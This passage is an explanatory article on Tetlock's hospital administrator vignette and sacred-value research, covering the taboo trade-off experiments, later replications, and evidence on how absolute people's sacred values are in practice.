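# Tetlock's hospital administrator vignette and taboo trade-offs

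## The administrator's choice and the idea of a sacred value

Tetlock's hospital administrator vignette is a short fictional case that psychologists wrote to study how people judge someone who weighs a child's life against money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) used it in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, in one of five experiments on thoughts that people consider wrong even to entertain. The vignette centers on a taboo trade-off, which is a choice between something a community holds sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money.

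The administrator, Robert, is director of health care management at a major hospital. Johnny, a very ill five-year-old, has been waiting for a liver transplant. Livers are expensive because local donors are scarce, and the transplant will cost the hospital $1,000,000. Robert can save Johnny or spend the money on "other hospital needs", such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors.

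Some participants read a different dilemma, in which Johnny and a six-year-old boy are equally sick, both are on the waiting list, and the hospital has only one liver. Robert must choose which boy receives it, and the choice does not involve money.

Every version then adds Robert's choice and how he reached it. Either he sees the decision as "an easy one" and makes it quickly, or he finds it very difficult and decides only "after much time, thought, and contemplation". Two dilemmas, two outcomes and two speeds make eight stories, and each participant read one. The sentence about speed matters most for the theory because it changes only what Robert thought beforehand while his act stays the same.

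The administrator must choose between saving a named five-year-old and spending the money on better equipment and doctors. That spending would presumably save patients too, but the story doesn't mention them. A reader who thought of those patients would see lives on both sides of the choice. Most hospital budget decisions offer a less clear contrast than the story does.

### Sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

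Tetlock and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats, openly or tacitly, as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so members may not compare it with limited values, trade it for them or otherwise mix the two. Secular values are the limited ones, such as money and convenience, which people routinely trade for each other.

The definition concerns what a community professes. It does not imply that any value is infinite or that members of the community behave as though it were, and the researchers concede in a footnote that people's choices may contradict what they profess. A sacred value need not be religious, and the researchers' examples include fundamentalists' faith in God, racial equality among liberals, and the autonomy of the individual among radical libertarians. Other psychologists work with the similar idea of "protected values", which Jonathan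 Baron and Mark Spranca defined in 1997 and which Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues discuss alongside sacred values.

Sacred and secular values can be paired in three ways. A routine trade-off sets one secular value against another, as in paying someone to clean the house. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, as in Robert's choice between Johnny's life and the $1,000,000. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as in his choice between two dying boys.

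Whether a transaction counts as routine or taboo depends on who is judging it. Tetlock and colleagues classed paying a doctor or a defence lawyer as routine, but expected some liberals to object that a market in medicine and law in effect puts a dollar value on life and justice.

### When comparing is itself the offence

Many comparisons are hard without being shameful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives a well-known example from the philosopher Joseph Raz of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. The person may struggle to decide for a long time, but nobody thinks worse of her for comparing the two.

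In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) use the term cognitive incommensurability for the everyday form of this problem, in which people balk at a comparison because they have neither the experience nor the cultural standards to make it. The proverbial example is apples and oranges, though shoppers do compare them and feel no embarrassment.

Constitutive incommensurability holds between two values when the act of comparing them damages one of them. As Fiske and Tetlock put it, "to compare is to destroy". Psychologists took the notion from Raz and from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, and the standard illustrations are children, friends and country. On this view, a father who calculates what sum he would take for his daughter has failed as a father as soon as he starts, and it hardly helps if the sum is enormous or he decides not to sell.

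Raz's own argument uses the example of friendship. Most people would refuse cash to give up a friend, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Yet many of them will move across the country for a better-paid job and let the friendship lapse. Raz thought the difference was symbolic. Taking the cash expresses the view that friendship has a price, while taking the job does not, because work and friends are both parts of a life and can legitimately compete for time. He concluded that only people who believe friendship and money are incomparable are capable of friendship.

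Robert's dilemma has features of both direct and indirect exchange. He is dividing up a budget, not taking cash to let Johnny die, which looks like the indirect and more respectable kind. Most people accept that there is a limit to what a government should spend on rescuing a sailor from a sunken submarine. But the vignette names the boy and the sum together and makes the choice between them explicit, so it reads much more like a direct swap.

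The philosopher Ruth Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, rejects Raz's conclusion. She asks how judging that a friendship is worth more than a dollar could disqualify someone from being a friend. She also points out that incomparability is symmetric, so calling friendship and money incomparable is a poor way to express high regard for friendship. Believing that friendship is vastly better than money does express that regard, and this belief is itself a very easy comparison. Friendship might even have lexical priority, meaning that the smallest gain in friendship outweighs any gain in money.

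The symmetry objection is a good one, and it also points to a tension in the psychologists' definition. Under that definition, a sacred value is infinitely important, which ranks it above other values, but it also precludes comparison, which rules out any ranking. On either reading, though, people who hold life sacred should think less of Robert the longer he takes to decide. If life always comes before money, he had nothing to think about, and his hesitation suggests that he doubts the ranking. If weighing a life against money is itself a violation, his hesitation prolonged it.

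### The sacred-value-protection model

That expectation conflicts with the two models of human judgment that had dominated the field. In one, people are intuitive scientists, who want to understand causes so that they can predict what will happen. In the other, they are intuitive economists, who want the option with the highest utility. Theorists disagree about how well people perform in either role, but in both models flexibility is a virtue and refusing to think about an option is a defect. Under the economist model, the Robert who decides slowly has done nothing wrong, because a million dollars has many uses and he considered the choice carefully.

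Tetlock and colleagues propose a third picture, the intuitive moralist-theologian, who struggles to protect sacred values from contamination both in private thought and in public standing. For such a person, flatly refusing to consider something can be admirable. The researchers grant that nobody can test this metaphor directly, so they test a more specific theory, the sacred-value-protection model, which makes predictions about outrage and "moral cleansing."

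In the model, moral outrage has three parts that should rise together. Observers who believe a decision maker has entertained a forbidden thought will judge his character harshly, feel anger or contempt towards him, and want him punished. They should also turn on bystanders who don't join in punishing him. This follows Durkheim's reasoning that an affront to shared morality unsettles the community and condemnation helps to restore it.

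The model's more distinctive prediction is that the longer observers think Robert weighed Johnny's life against the money, the more outrage they should feel, even if he ends up saving the boy. In the tragic version, where Robert must choose which of two children to save, the effect should reverse. Long deliberation honours the gravity of that choice, so he should seem wiser for taking his time, whichever boy he picks. The experiment needed both dilemmas because people who simply disliked slow decisions, or simply admired thoroughness, would judge the delay the same way in each. Participants did treat the delay as a fault in the first story and a merit in the second, which only a difference in what Robert was weighing could explain.

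Moral cleansing concerns the observers themselves. According to the model, people who merely contemplate a taboo trade-off feel tainted by it and look for a way to reaffirm the value at stake. The proposed explanation draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's argument that the mind briefly accepts a proposition before it can reject it, so even readers who reject the trade-off have, in a sense, first agreed to it. The longer they contemplate it, the more tainted they should feel. To measure the effect, the experimenters asked participants how willing they would be to volunteer for a city campaign to increase organ donations.

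The model differs here from older theories of how people protect their self-image. Cognitive dissonance theory, in most of its forms, starts with something a person has done against his own convictions, but readers of the vignette have only read it. Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory holds that people can repair a damaged self-image in almost any area, so a success in one can make up for an embarrassment in another. Tetlock and colleagues expect people to make the repair mainly in the area where the damage occurred. They also say their model would be refuted if people exposed to a taboo trade-off did less cleansing after being told that a personality test showed they were intelligent, because that would mean the cleansing was about self-esteem. They did not test this in any of the five experiments.

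### Why some sales are taboo

The model initially included no assumptions about which values are sacred. To identify them, Tetlock and colleagues turn to the anthropologist Alan Fiske's relational theory, which holds that people everywhere build their relationships from four basic kinds of relation. Each kind permits some comparisons and makes others meaningless. Fiske and Tetlock illustrate this with the different things a guest may owe for a dinner.

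| Relation | How it works | Comparisons that make sense | What the guest owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Members share freely and keep no accounts | Inside or outside the group | A hug, to the mother who cooked Thanksgiving dinner |
| Authority ranking | People defer to those above them | Higher or lower | Respect and perhaps loyalty, to a president who gives a state dinner |
| Equality matching | Turns and favours balance out | How many turns someone is behind | A dinner in return, to a colleague |
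| Market pricing | Prices and wages govern exchange | Ratios between any goods at all | The bill, at a restaurant |

Asking one's mother for the bill would be an offensive joke, and it would hurt if the guest insisted. In another example, five people are to share a car pool, and the newcomer, who owns a Mercedes, proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth because her car is more comfortable. Anyone who has bought a car has made that sort of calculation, so the arithmetic is not the problem. The offer grates because a car pool runs on taking turns.

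On this account, a sale becomes taboo when someone applies market pricing where another kind of relationship governs. Modern democracies give each citizen one vote, which is equality matching. A market in votes would make them more like company meetings, where each share carries a vote. Raising children belongs to communal sharing, so auctioning adoption rights treats a child as a commodity. Tetlock and colleagues report that most people say they would still object if auctions proved an efficient way to place babies with the families who most valued them and could best care for them. This is some evidence that people object to the pricing itself, whatever its results.

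Fiske and Tetlock also try to predict how bad each crossing will seem. They arrange the relations in the order of the table and suggest that outrage grows with the number of steps, so that putting a price on something communal, three steps away, is the worst. Crossings in the other direction disturb people less. For example, people may buy a present to give, but not sell one they have received. Much of this was hypothesis, supported at the time by pilot studies and ethnography. Selling a vote, one of the standard examples, fits the ordering badly. It moves only one step, from equality matching to market pricing, which should make it merely gauche, yet American law forbids it. The ordering was meant only as a general tendency, and it fits the sale of kidneys and children better than the sale of votes.

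A deeper difficulty is that each culture decides what falls under each of the four relations, and the decisions vary. Among the Moose of Burkina Faso, neighbours will gladly help cultivate a man's fields in return for beer or food and the promise of help later, but would be insulted by an offer of wages, even though the same people work for wages when they migrate. Americans during the Civil War could lawfully pay a substitute to serve in the army, which now seems wrong to most of their descendants. The theory can therefore explain outrage only once an investigator knows which relation applies, but outrage is one of the clearest signs of that. To avoid circular reasoning, the investigator needs other evidence, such as law or settled custom.

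Custom supports two ways of thinking about a hospital's decisions. A hospital pays salaries and buys equipment at market prices, and no one minds. But people expect its care for the sick to follow need, at least when the patient is a dying child. Robert's $1,000,000 choice applies market thinking to that communal duty, and the two ways of thinking are the furthest apart in the scheme. When two boys need one liver, both claims are communal. Fiske and Tetlock expect people to find such a conflict intelligible, however painful it is, and compare it to *Sophie's Choice*, the novel in which a concentration camp guard forces a mother to choose between her two children.

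## What the experiment measured and found

Tetlock and colleagues gave the vignette to 228 people, so about 28 read each of the eight versions. The paper contains almost nothing about who these people were, except that, unlike in another experiment, the researchers made no special effort to find political extremists.

After reading, participants rated Robert's decision on 7-point scales, such as good to bad, wise to foolish and moral to immoral. They also rated how fair it was and how disgusted, upset or sad it made them feel. Then they gave their views on whether Robert should lose his job, whether he should be punished, and whether they would end their friendship with him if they had been friends. The question about the organ-donation campaign came last.

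The researchers combined the ratings into two scores using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together. The moral outrage score combined six ratings: bad, foolish, negative, immoral, unfair and disgusting. The punishment score combined the three questions about consequences. Both scores run from 1, the mildest response, to 7, the harshest, with 4 as the midpoint.

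"Outrage" is a strong word for the first score, because five of its six parts are judgments of the decision and only disgust is clearly an emotion. The score excludes the ratings for upset and sadness, and the researchers did not ask participants in this experiment whether they were angry.

### What Robert chose and how long he took

| Dilemma | Robert's choice | Mean outrage, quick and easy | Mean outrage, slow and difficult |
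|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1,000,000 (taboo) | Other hospital needs | about 5.1 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or $1,000,000 (taboo) | Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or another boy (tragic) | The other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Johnny or another boy (tragic) | Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

In the taboo dilemma, Robert's choice affected outrage more than the speed of his decision did. Outrage averaged 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. In the tragic dilemma, which boy he saved made almost no difference to outrage.

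When Robert was weighing Johnny's life against money, outrage was higher if he decided slowly (an average of 4.48) than if he decided quickly (3.23). The effect reversed when he was choosing between two boys, with outrage averaging 3.18 if he decided slowly and 4.37 if he decided quickly. The sacred-value-protection model had predicted this reversal, though the ratings do not show why participants responded this way.

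In the taboo dilemma, long thought raised outrage mostly when Robert saved the boy. In those versions, outrage rose by almost two points, from 1.51 when he decided quickly to 3.43 when he decided slowly. When he refused to pay for the transplant, long thought raised outrage by only about 0.6 points, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared individual versions.

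Robert drew the least outrage of the eight versions when he quickly decided to save Johnny, with a mean score close to the bottom of the scale. When he saved Johnny after long thought, mean outrage was still below the midpoint. It was about the same as when he thought long and hard about which of two boys to save, and lower than when he chose between the boys quickly. These means do not support two popular accounts that make the findings more dramatic. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in an essay that most subjects were angry that Robert even considered the question, and a blog summary of a book by the psychologist Paul Bloom says that participants disapproved whatever he chose.

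Robert earned much less approval for saving the child when he thought about the decision for a long time. Some participants may well still have been angry with him, but Tetlock and colleagues report averages, not how many people disapproved, so their paper doesn't show whether most participants disapproved.

### Punishment and moral cleansing

The punishment scores followed a similar pattern at a lower level. In the taboo dilemma, Robert scored about 4.1 when he thought at length and then let five-year-old Johnny die to pay for equipment and salaries, significantly higher than in any other version. The quick refusal scored 3.35, the slow rescue about 3.1 and the quick rescue 1.66. In the tragic dilemma, participants were harsher on a quick choice (3.37 if he saved the other boy and 3.29 if he saved Johnny) than on a slow one (2.24 and 1.92). Even the score of 4.1 is barely above the midpoint,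 so on average participants were roughly neutral about punishing Robert for the slow refusal.

Participants who read a taboo version were more willing to help the organ-donation campaign than those who read a tragic one (means of 4.88 and 4.06). Willingness was highest when Robert had thought for a long time about the money, and it was almost the same whether he then saved Johnny (about 5.3) or refused (5.36). It was only 4.17 when he saved Johnny quickly.

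Outrage and cleansing differed most clearly in the slow rescue, where outrage was moderate but cleansing was close to its maximum. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants could hardly condemn a man who had done the right thing in the end, but felt uneasy that he had nearly chosen otherwise and might do so next time. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

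The researchers also offer a second explanation for the cleansing results. Whether or not participants felt tainted, they may have concluded from the story that hospitals need more organs and volunteered as a sensible response to that need. The researchers think both processes may be at work and say that further experiments could separate them.

The design provides some evidence that people didn't offer help only because they had learned of the shortage of local donors. Every version mentions the shortage, and it is most obvious in the tragic dilemma, where one boy will die because there is only one liver. If the shortage were the only reason, the tragic versions should have produced at least as many offers of help as the taboo ones, but they produced fewer. The shortage also doesn't easily explain why Robert's speed made a difference, unless a long struggle over the decision made the shortage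 itself seem more serious.

The cleansing effect was small, accounting for about 7% of the variation in participants' answers. Those answers were only statements of intention, on a questionnaire, about a campaign that nobody then asked them to join. The researchers did not check whether anyone gave time or signed a donor card.

### The other four experiments

Experiment 1 tested more directly whether contact with a taboo trade-off changes what people say they will do. Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups and selected 90 with consistent ideological views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged whether people should be free to make various transactions. Five were routine, such as buying food or paying a lawyer. Nine were taboo, including the sale of body parts, votes, adoption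 rights for orphans and sexual favours, and paying someone else to serve one's jail sentence.

Outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. The score here also included the wish to punish, so these figures are not directly comparable with Robert's. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo trades, while libertarians hardly minded them. In written comments, libertarians directed their anger mainly at "moral busy bodies" who invent harms to third parties to justify regulation. Socialists were the group most offended by the routine trades, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. The sample included few libertarians and socialists, so the size of these differences is uncertain, but the pattern fits the idea that each community decides for itself what money may buy.

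To measure cleansing, the researchers asked the students whether they would volunteer to fight a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they saw the list of trades and half afterwards. Liberals averaged 5.68 if they had already read the list and 4.35 if they had not. Conservatives averaged 5.46 and 4.48. The order made no difference to libertarians, who approved of selling adoption rights, or to socialists, who were already keen to stop it.

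This is better evidence for a cleansing effect than the hospital vignette, because the students who answered first serve as a baseline. The hospital experiment had no group that answered the organ-donation question without reading about Robert. But here too the result could have a practical explanation, since a list of things people might buy and sell could make the ballot proposal seem more threatening.

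The remaining experiments dealt with other kinds of forbidden thought. In Experiment 3, 199 undergraduates judged an insurance executive who had to decide whether to sell policies in high-risk towns. Racial liberals objected most strongly to higher prices for those towns when they learned that most of the residents were Black. In Experiment 4, 330 people played insurance agents, and some learned that the risk figures they had just used were closely correlated with the racial makeup of neighbourhoods. Liberals then cut their prices by an average of $190, compared with $22 for everyone else, and expressed more interest in a rally for racial equality. In Experiment 5, 225 undergraduates considered "what if" claims about the life of Jesus, or similar claims with no religious content. Christian fundamentalists were the most outraged by the religious claims, and the most likely to say afterwards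 that they would do more for religious causes in the coming year.

One result from Experiment 4 does not fit the model well. The liberals who had used the racially tainted figures were also more willing to help search for a missing student, which has nothing to do with race. Tetlock and colleagues concede that this result favours Steele's self-affirmation theory, in which people can repair their self-image through acts unrelated to what damaged it.

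### Decision speed as a sign of character

A simpler explanation for why Robert's speed might matter is that observers treat speed as a clue to motives, as Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) argue in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*. They compare a moral decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives, which ends quickly if one side is much stronger. A quick decision therefore suggests certainty, which in turn suggests that the person's motives were almost entirely good or almost entirely bad, while a slow decision suggests that they were mixed.

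In their first experiment, 119 students and local residents in Berkeley read about two men who had each found a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly what to do, and the other deliberated for a long time. Participants thought worse of the quick one when both men kept the money, but better of him when both handed the wallet in. Each man's apparent certainty accounted for the difference.

The second experiment involved a taboo trade-off. Pamela, a struggling mother of two, has a wealthy employer who is unusually attached to her son. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy, and she suspects that his intentions are bad. She takes either three seconds or three days to answer. The 553 students judged her more harshly if she sold her son after three seconds than after three days. They judged her slightly more favorably for a quick refusal than for a slow one, but that difference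 was not statistically significant.

If Robert saves Johnny, this account and the sacred-value-protection model both predict that he should look worse for being slow. On this account, that is because his delay suggests that the money tempted him. The predictions diverge if he lets Johnny die. If comparing life with money is itself the offence, a slow refusal should look worse than a quick one because it adds a long comparison to a bad choice. If observers are judging his motives, the quick refusal should look worse because it suggests that he barely valued the boy's life.

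Critcher and colleagues therefore repeated that part of the original experiment. They gave 181 Cornell undergraduates the version in which Robert lets Johnny die, with the original wording for his quick or slow decision and the original punishment questions, this time on a 9-point scale. In a reversal of the original result, the students were harsher on the quick Robert (mean 4.15) than on the slow one (3.39).

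In a modified version, each participant read about two hospital directors, one quick and one slow, and rated their moral character. When both directors let the child die, participants thought worse of the quick one. When both saved him, they thought slightly better of the quick one. Critcher and colleagues conclude that the findings from 2000 were "most likely anomalous".

That conclusion seems right for the refusals. The replication had about 90 readers for each version, roughly three times as many as the original. It used the punishment score, on which Tetlock and colleagues had found their clearest difference between a slow refusal and a quick one. Their outrage score had not shown a significant difference. The samples may have differed in some way that matters, but that is hard to assess without a description of the original participants.

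Tetlock's and Critcher's teams both found that people think less of a man who hesitates before saving the child. But Critcher and colleagues did not repeat the tragic dilemma, and their account makes no prediction for cases where observers cannot tell which choice is right. It could perhaps be extended to these cases, since a man who chooses quickly between two dying boys may seem to care little about the one he doesn't save. If so, explaining the reversal between the two dilemmas would not require a special rule against comparing lives with money.

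Tetlock and colleagues varied ease and speed together, which makes it harder to choose between these explanations. The slow Robert also "finds this decision very difficult", so readers know he was torn without inferring it from the time he took. They may have been reacting to his difficulty, to the delay or to both. Later tests with the hospital story and similar dilemmas mentioned the time taken but not the difficulty. In these tests, speed had a small effect on how people judged the decision maker and almost none on how they judged the decision. What the decision maker chose had a far larger effect on both.

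## How absolute sacred values are in practice

When a community calls life priceless, that is its expressed preference, or what people say they value. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that this may differ from its revealed preference, which is what people show they value when a choice forces them to give something up.

The literal claim that sacred values have infinite worth is easy to rule out. Even a tiny chance of losing something infinitely valuable would outweigh any ordinary benefit, because a small fraction of infinity is still infinite. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives the example of someone who places infinite value on her own life. She could not risk crossing a street to pick up a large cheque, yet nearly everyone would cross. It is still an open question whether people treat sacred values differently from things they merely value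 very highly.

### Easy refusals

If a sacred value works as a rule, choices that involve it should take little thought. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) tested this by asking students at the University of Zurich to make the decisions themselves. In one taboo scenario, the student is president of a village council after a severe flood and must choose between better flood protection and improving the look of the village square. In the tragic scenarios, the choice is between two important goods, such as safety at work and protection of the environment. The routine scenario is about a job offer.

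| Trade-off | Difficulty, Experiment 1 (1–7) | Negative feelings, Experiment 1 (1–7) | Difficulty, Experiment 2 (1–7) | Negative feelings, Experiment 2 (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.34 | 3.28 | 3.11 | 2.07 |
| Routine | 2.89 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 1.86 |
| Tragic | 5.25 | 4.75 | 4.64 | 2.74 |

In the first experiment, with 83 students in the analysis, taboo choices felt worse than routine ones but were easier to make. In the second, with 130 students, taboo choices were again easier, but the difference in feelings was not significant. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value serves as a rule of thumb, so people can stop weighing the options once one of them involves it. People who find such choices easy may not understand why Robert found his so hard.

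The scenarios allow a more ordinary explanation. A village that has just flooded has good practical reasons to prefer flood protection to a prettier square, so someone who only compared the benefits would also find the choice easy. The students also gave the favoured option in the taboo scenarios an average of less than 5 on a 7-point scale of sacredness, which is some way short of absolute.

Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, looked at whether people refuse such trades because the questions confuse them. At the University of Oregon, 248 participants judged proposals such as logging old-growth trees in a national park to harvest organisms that might lead to a drug for multiple sclerosis. Those who did not favour a proposal gave the smallest yearly saving that would win their approval. Disapproval was consistent across the rating scales and the dollar question,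 and it came mainly from feeling. The researchers concluded that even the dollar answers are better read as attitudes than as prices, so someone who demands a billion dollars may just be refusing.

### Offers that make a deal worse

Until somebody makes an offer, it is hard to tell whether a person refuses to sell at any price or just has a very high one. If people have a price, adding money to a deal should make it at least slightly more attractive. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students.

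The researchers first identified "moral absolutists", who rejected a compromise however great the benefit to their people. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees. Each participant then responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal created two states and required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. A second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In a third, the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The basic deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so this concession was meant to be purely symbolic.

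Settlers and students who were not absolutists reacted as an economist would expect, with less anger and less support for violent opposition when the deal included a material benefit. The benefit made absolutists in all three groups more hostile. Another version offered settlers a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism instead of cash, and it also backfired.

Symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, and the odds that a settler would strongly support a violent response fell by about three quarters. Participants did not think deals with these concessions were more likely to succeed, so better prospects for peace can't easily explain the change.

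If people simply put a high price on their sacred values, offering more money would not have made the deal worse in their eyes. But people who had ruled out a compromise whatever the benefit softened when the other side also gave up something sacred, so they seem to have been rejecting a particular kind of payment. Ginges and colleagues accept that sacred values are not infinitely valuable.

Similar work in Iran suggests that an issue can become sacred quickly. In *Emerging sacred values* (2009), Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues surveyed 75 Iranians. An offer of $40 billion to end the nuclear programme raised predicted anger among those who held the programme sacred, but only eight people did. In a follow-up, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues asked 1,418 people about nuclear energy, and 14% said Iran should not give it up however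 great the benefits. Among these 193 people, adding either $40 billion or a threat of sanctions to a deal lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Suspicion that the deal was a trick did not explain the effect.

A parallel experiment asked 579 people about nuclear weapons. Almost the same share, 13%, held the weapons programme sacred, yet money and threats did not backfire. This may mean that people can call something non-negotiable without reacting to offers as the settlers did. The sample may also have been too small to show the effect, since that 13% was only 75 people and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant.

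Researchers in this tradition still hold the general view. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review, warns that attempts to buy off or punish the most committed fighters "could well backfire", though it grants that calculations about power and resources may also play a part. But the experiments on peace and nuclear deals measured reactions to imaginary offers, so participants lost nothing by refusing, even though they cared deeply about the issues.

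### Selling answers for real money

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, did offer real money. Forty-three adults chose between paired statements on 62 topics, from whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi to whether they were willing to kill an innocent person. They could then name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that gave the opposite answer, or refuse to sell. On average, participants named a price for 58.6% of their answers, with individuals ranging from 8.1% to 100%.

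32 of the participants had read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about the auction. Statements about answers they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Earlier studies had linked the first area to judgments of right and wrong and the second to recalling rules. Statements about answers they later offered for sale produced more activity in parietal areas that the researchers associated with weighing costs and benefits. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules and do not calculate their worth.

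The scans are consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it. The temporoparietal junction is also active when people think about what others believe, and the researchers found no clear difference in two other regions where they expected signs of calculation. Participants' own accounts of their reasoning are at least as informative. They gave "right and wrong" as the basis for 73.2% of their choices on values they would not sell, and for 27.8% of their other choices.

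The auction was also a weak test of temptation. Each person's payment was an average over all the items, so selling one more answer could add at most about $1.60, and people who kept their belief in God out of the auction gave up very little money. Signing didn't commit anyone to anything.

Participants put more answers up for sale than their earlier hypothetical replies suggested they would. This may not show a gap between expressed and revealed preferences, because the two questions were different. The hypothetical one asked, for instance, whether any sum would persuade a believer to disavow God for life, while the auction required only a signature.

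### Where the refusal gives way

Other experiments tested the refusal to make trade-offs. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca argued that protected values express absolute rules about actions that apply whatever the consequences. People who hold them should therefore care little about how much damage a forbidden act does, and they often deny that any trade-off is necessary. Lim and Baron found these traits in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and the values did not seem to be a pose or simply a sign of strong feeling.

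People may treat values as absolute because they haven't thought very hard about them. Baron and Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 acts, including felling an old-growth forest and exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. On average, students called 57% of the acts unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to imagine benefits that would justify these acts, they thought of some in about half the cases, but they withdrew only 10% of their absolute answers. Most of the students who had just thought of an exception stood by the rule, which makes more sense if the rule expressed a commitment than if it was a factual claim about every possible benefit.

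People's willingness to make exceptions also depends on the reason. In a second experiment with a similar list, participants accepted economic benefits as a justification in 11% of cases and saving a human life in 30%. In 38% of cases, they could not imagine any situation that would make the act acceptable.

Later experiments in the series showed that people were less likely to treat a value as absolute when the harm was small or unlikely. This finding bears most directly on infinite worth, since the size and probability of the harm should not matter if the value is infinite. People also resolved conflicts between two protected values much as they resolved other conflicts, although they tended to think such conflicts did not really happen.

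The evidence is mixed on whether people with protected values disregard the amount of harm, as the theory predicts they will. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of measuring preferences. With one, people who held protected values paid less attention to quantities than others did, as earlier studies had found, but with the other they paid more. Some of the apparent rigidity may therefore come from how researchers ask the question.

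Describing a trade-off differently can also weaken opposition to it. Tetlock and colleagues report that people object less to a market in human organs if they are convinced that it would save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation. Tetlock (2003) writes more generally that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as a routine or tragic one, and he calls the resulting moral boundaries "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible".

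The organ example is weaker evidence of flexibility than it first appears. If a market saves lives, there are lives on both sides of the choice, so someone who always puts life before money can support it without compromising that value. Clearer evidence would be people changing their choice when only its wording changed. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin found that wording swayed people with few protected values but not those with strong ones.

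People's commitment to a sacred value can also weaken without anyone asking them to trade it. *Instrumental use erodes sacred values* (Ruttan, 2021) describes how this can happen when people see others invoke the value for financial or reputational gain. Ruttan and Loran Nordgren ran seven studies on organisations that promote values such as patriotism, diversity or racial justice for purposes like profit. Ruttan discusses the studies with Gallagher in *Rachel Ruttan on Business' Role in Eroding Sacred Values*.

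This is hard to reconcile with moral cleansing, which predicts that people reaffirm a value after encountering a breach of it. The difference may be whether they notice the breach. A proposal to auction orphans is an obvious one, but a company that praises diversity because it is good for business appears to support the value. If that is right, sacred values are weakened less by open attacks than by people who endorse them for practical gain.

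### Sacred and pseudo-sacred values

Some theorists think no sacred value is absolute. Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred* quotes the negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson as arguing in 1998 that truly sacred values cannot exist because everyone "has their price". Thompson derives this from the definition of a utility function, so it is an assumption of the theory rather than an observation. The claim is hard to reconcile with the settlers who became angrier as the offer improved.

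Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic argue more carefully in *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) that deference to sacred values must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can fund every sacred cause without limit. They point out that psychologists have documented this deference mostly when little was at stake. Budgets will put an implied price on these values whether or not anyone admits it, and politicians will blame each other for the result. On this view, a value is pseudo-sacred if people declare it absolute but compromise when upholding it becomes too expensive. The researchers also say that people are strongly attracted to moral absolutes, and that this attraction may even be essential to social cohesion.

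The suggestion that sacred values are only pseudo-sacred is right about most of the experiments, because it concerns what people lose by refusing a trade-off. Readers of the vignette had nothing to lose by condemning Robert, and the Zurich students were not actually running a village. Ginges and colleagues designed their surveys partly as a reply to this suggestion. Their participants did have a great deal at stake in the conflict, but they lost nothing by refusing a deal in a survey.

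Their evidence that people refuse trade-offs even when refusing harms them comes from politics. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, observed in 2006 that the Hamas-led government would not say that it recognised Israel's right to exist, even though its refusal brought an international boycott, unpaid government workers, hunger and the risk of assassination. Accepting those consequences is a revealed preference, though a government may also have tactical reasons to hold out. In the same month, a Hamas spokesman said that if Israel apologised for 1948, his side could talk about negotiating over the right of return. This suggests that an apology might change Hamas's position even though money could not.

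A convincing test would raise in steps what people actually lose by refusing and see whether they give way. It could show that a value was pseudo-sacred but could not quite prove that it was sacred, because someone who turns down a million dollars might take ten million. Testing for the backfire effect avoids this problem because it measures whether an offer makes people more or less willing to compromise, not how large an offer they will refuse. Researchers would need to find the effect with real offers and check that people were not simply taking a large offer as a sign of a bad deal.

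Accepting an offer would not show whether a person's value was absolute either. Baron and Leshner note that people who break one of their values may regret it and still hold the value. Someone who sells and is pleased with the bargain probably had a price all along, but someone who is ashamed of selling may have held the value sincerely and failed to live up to it.

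## Whether lives must have a price, and how to specify sacred values

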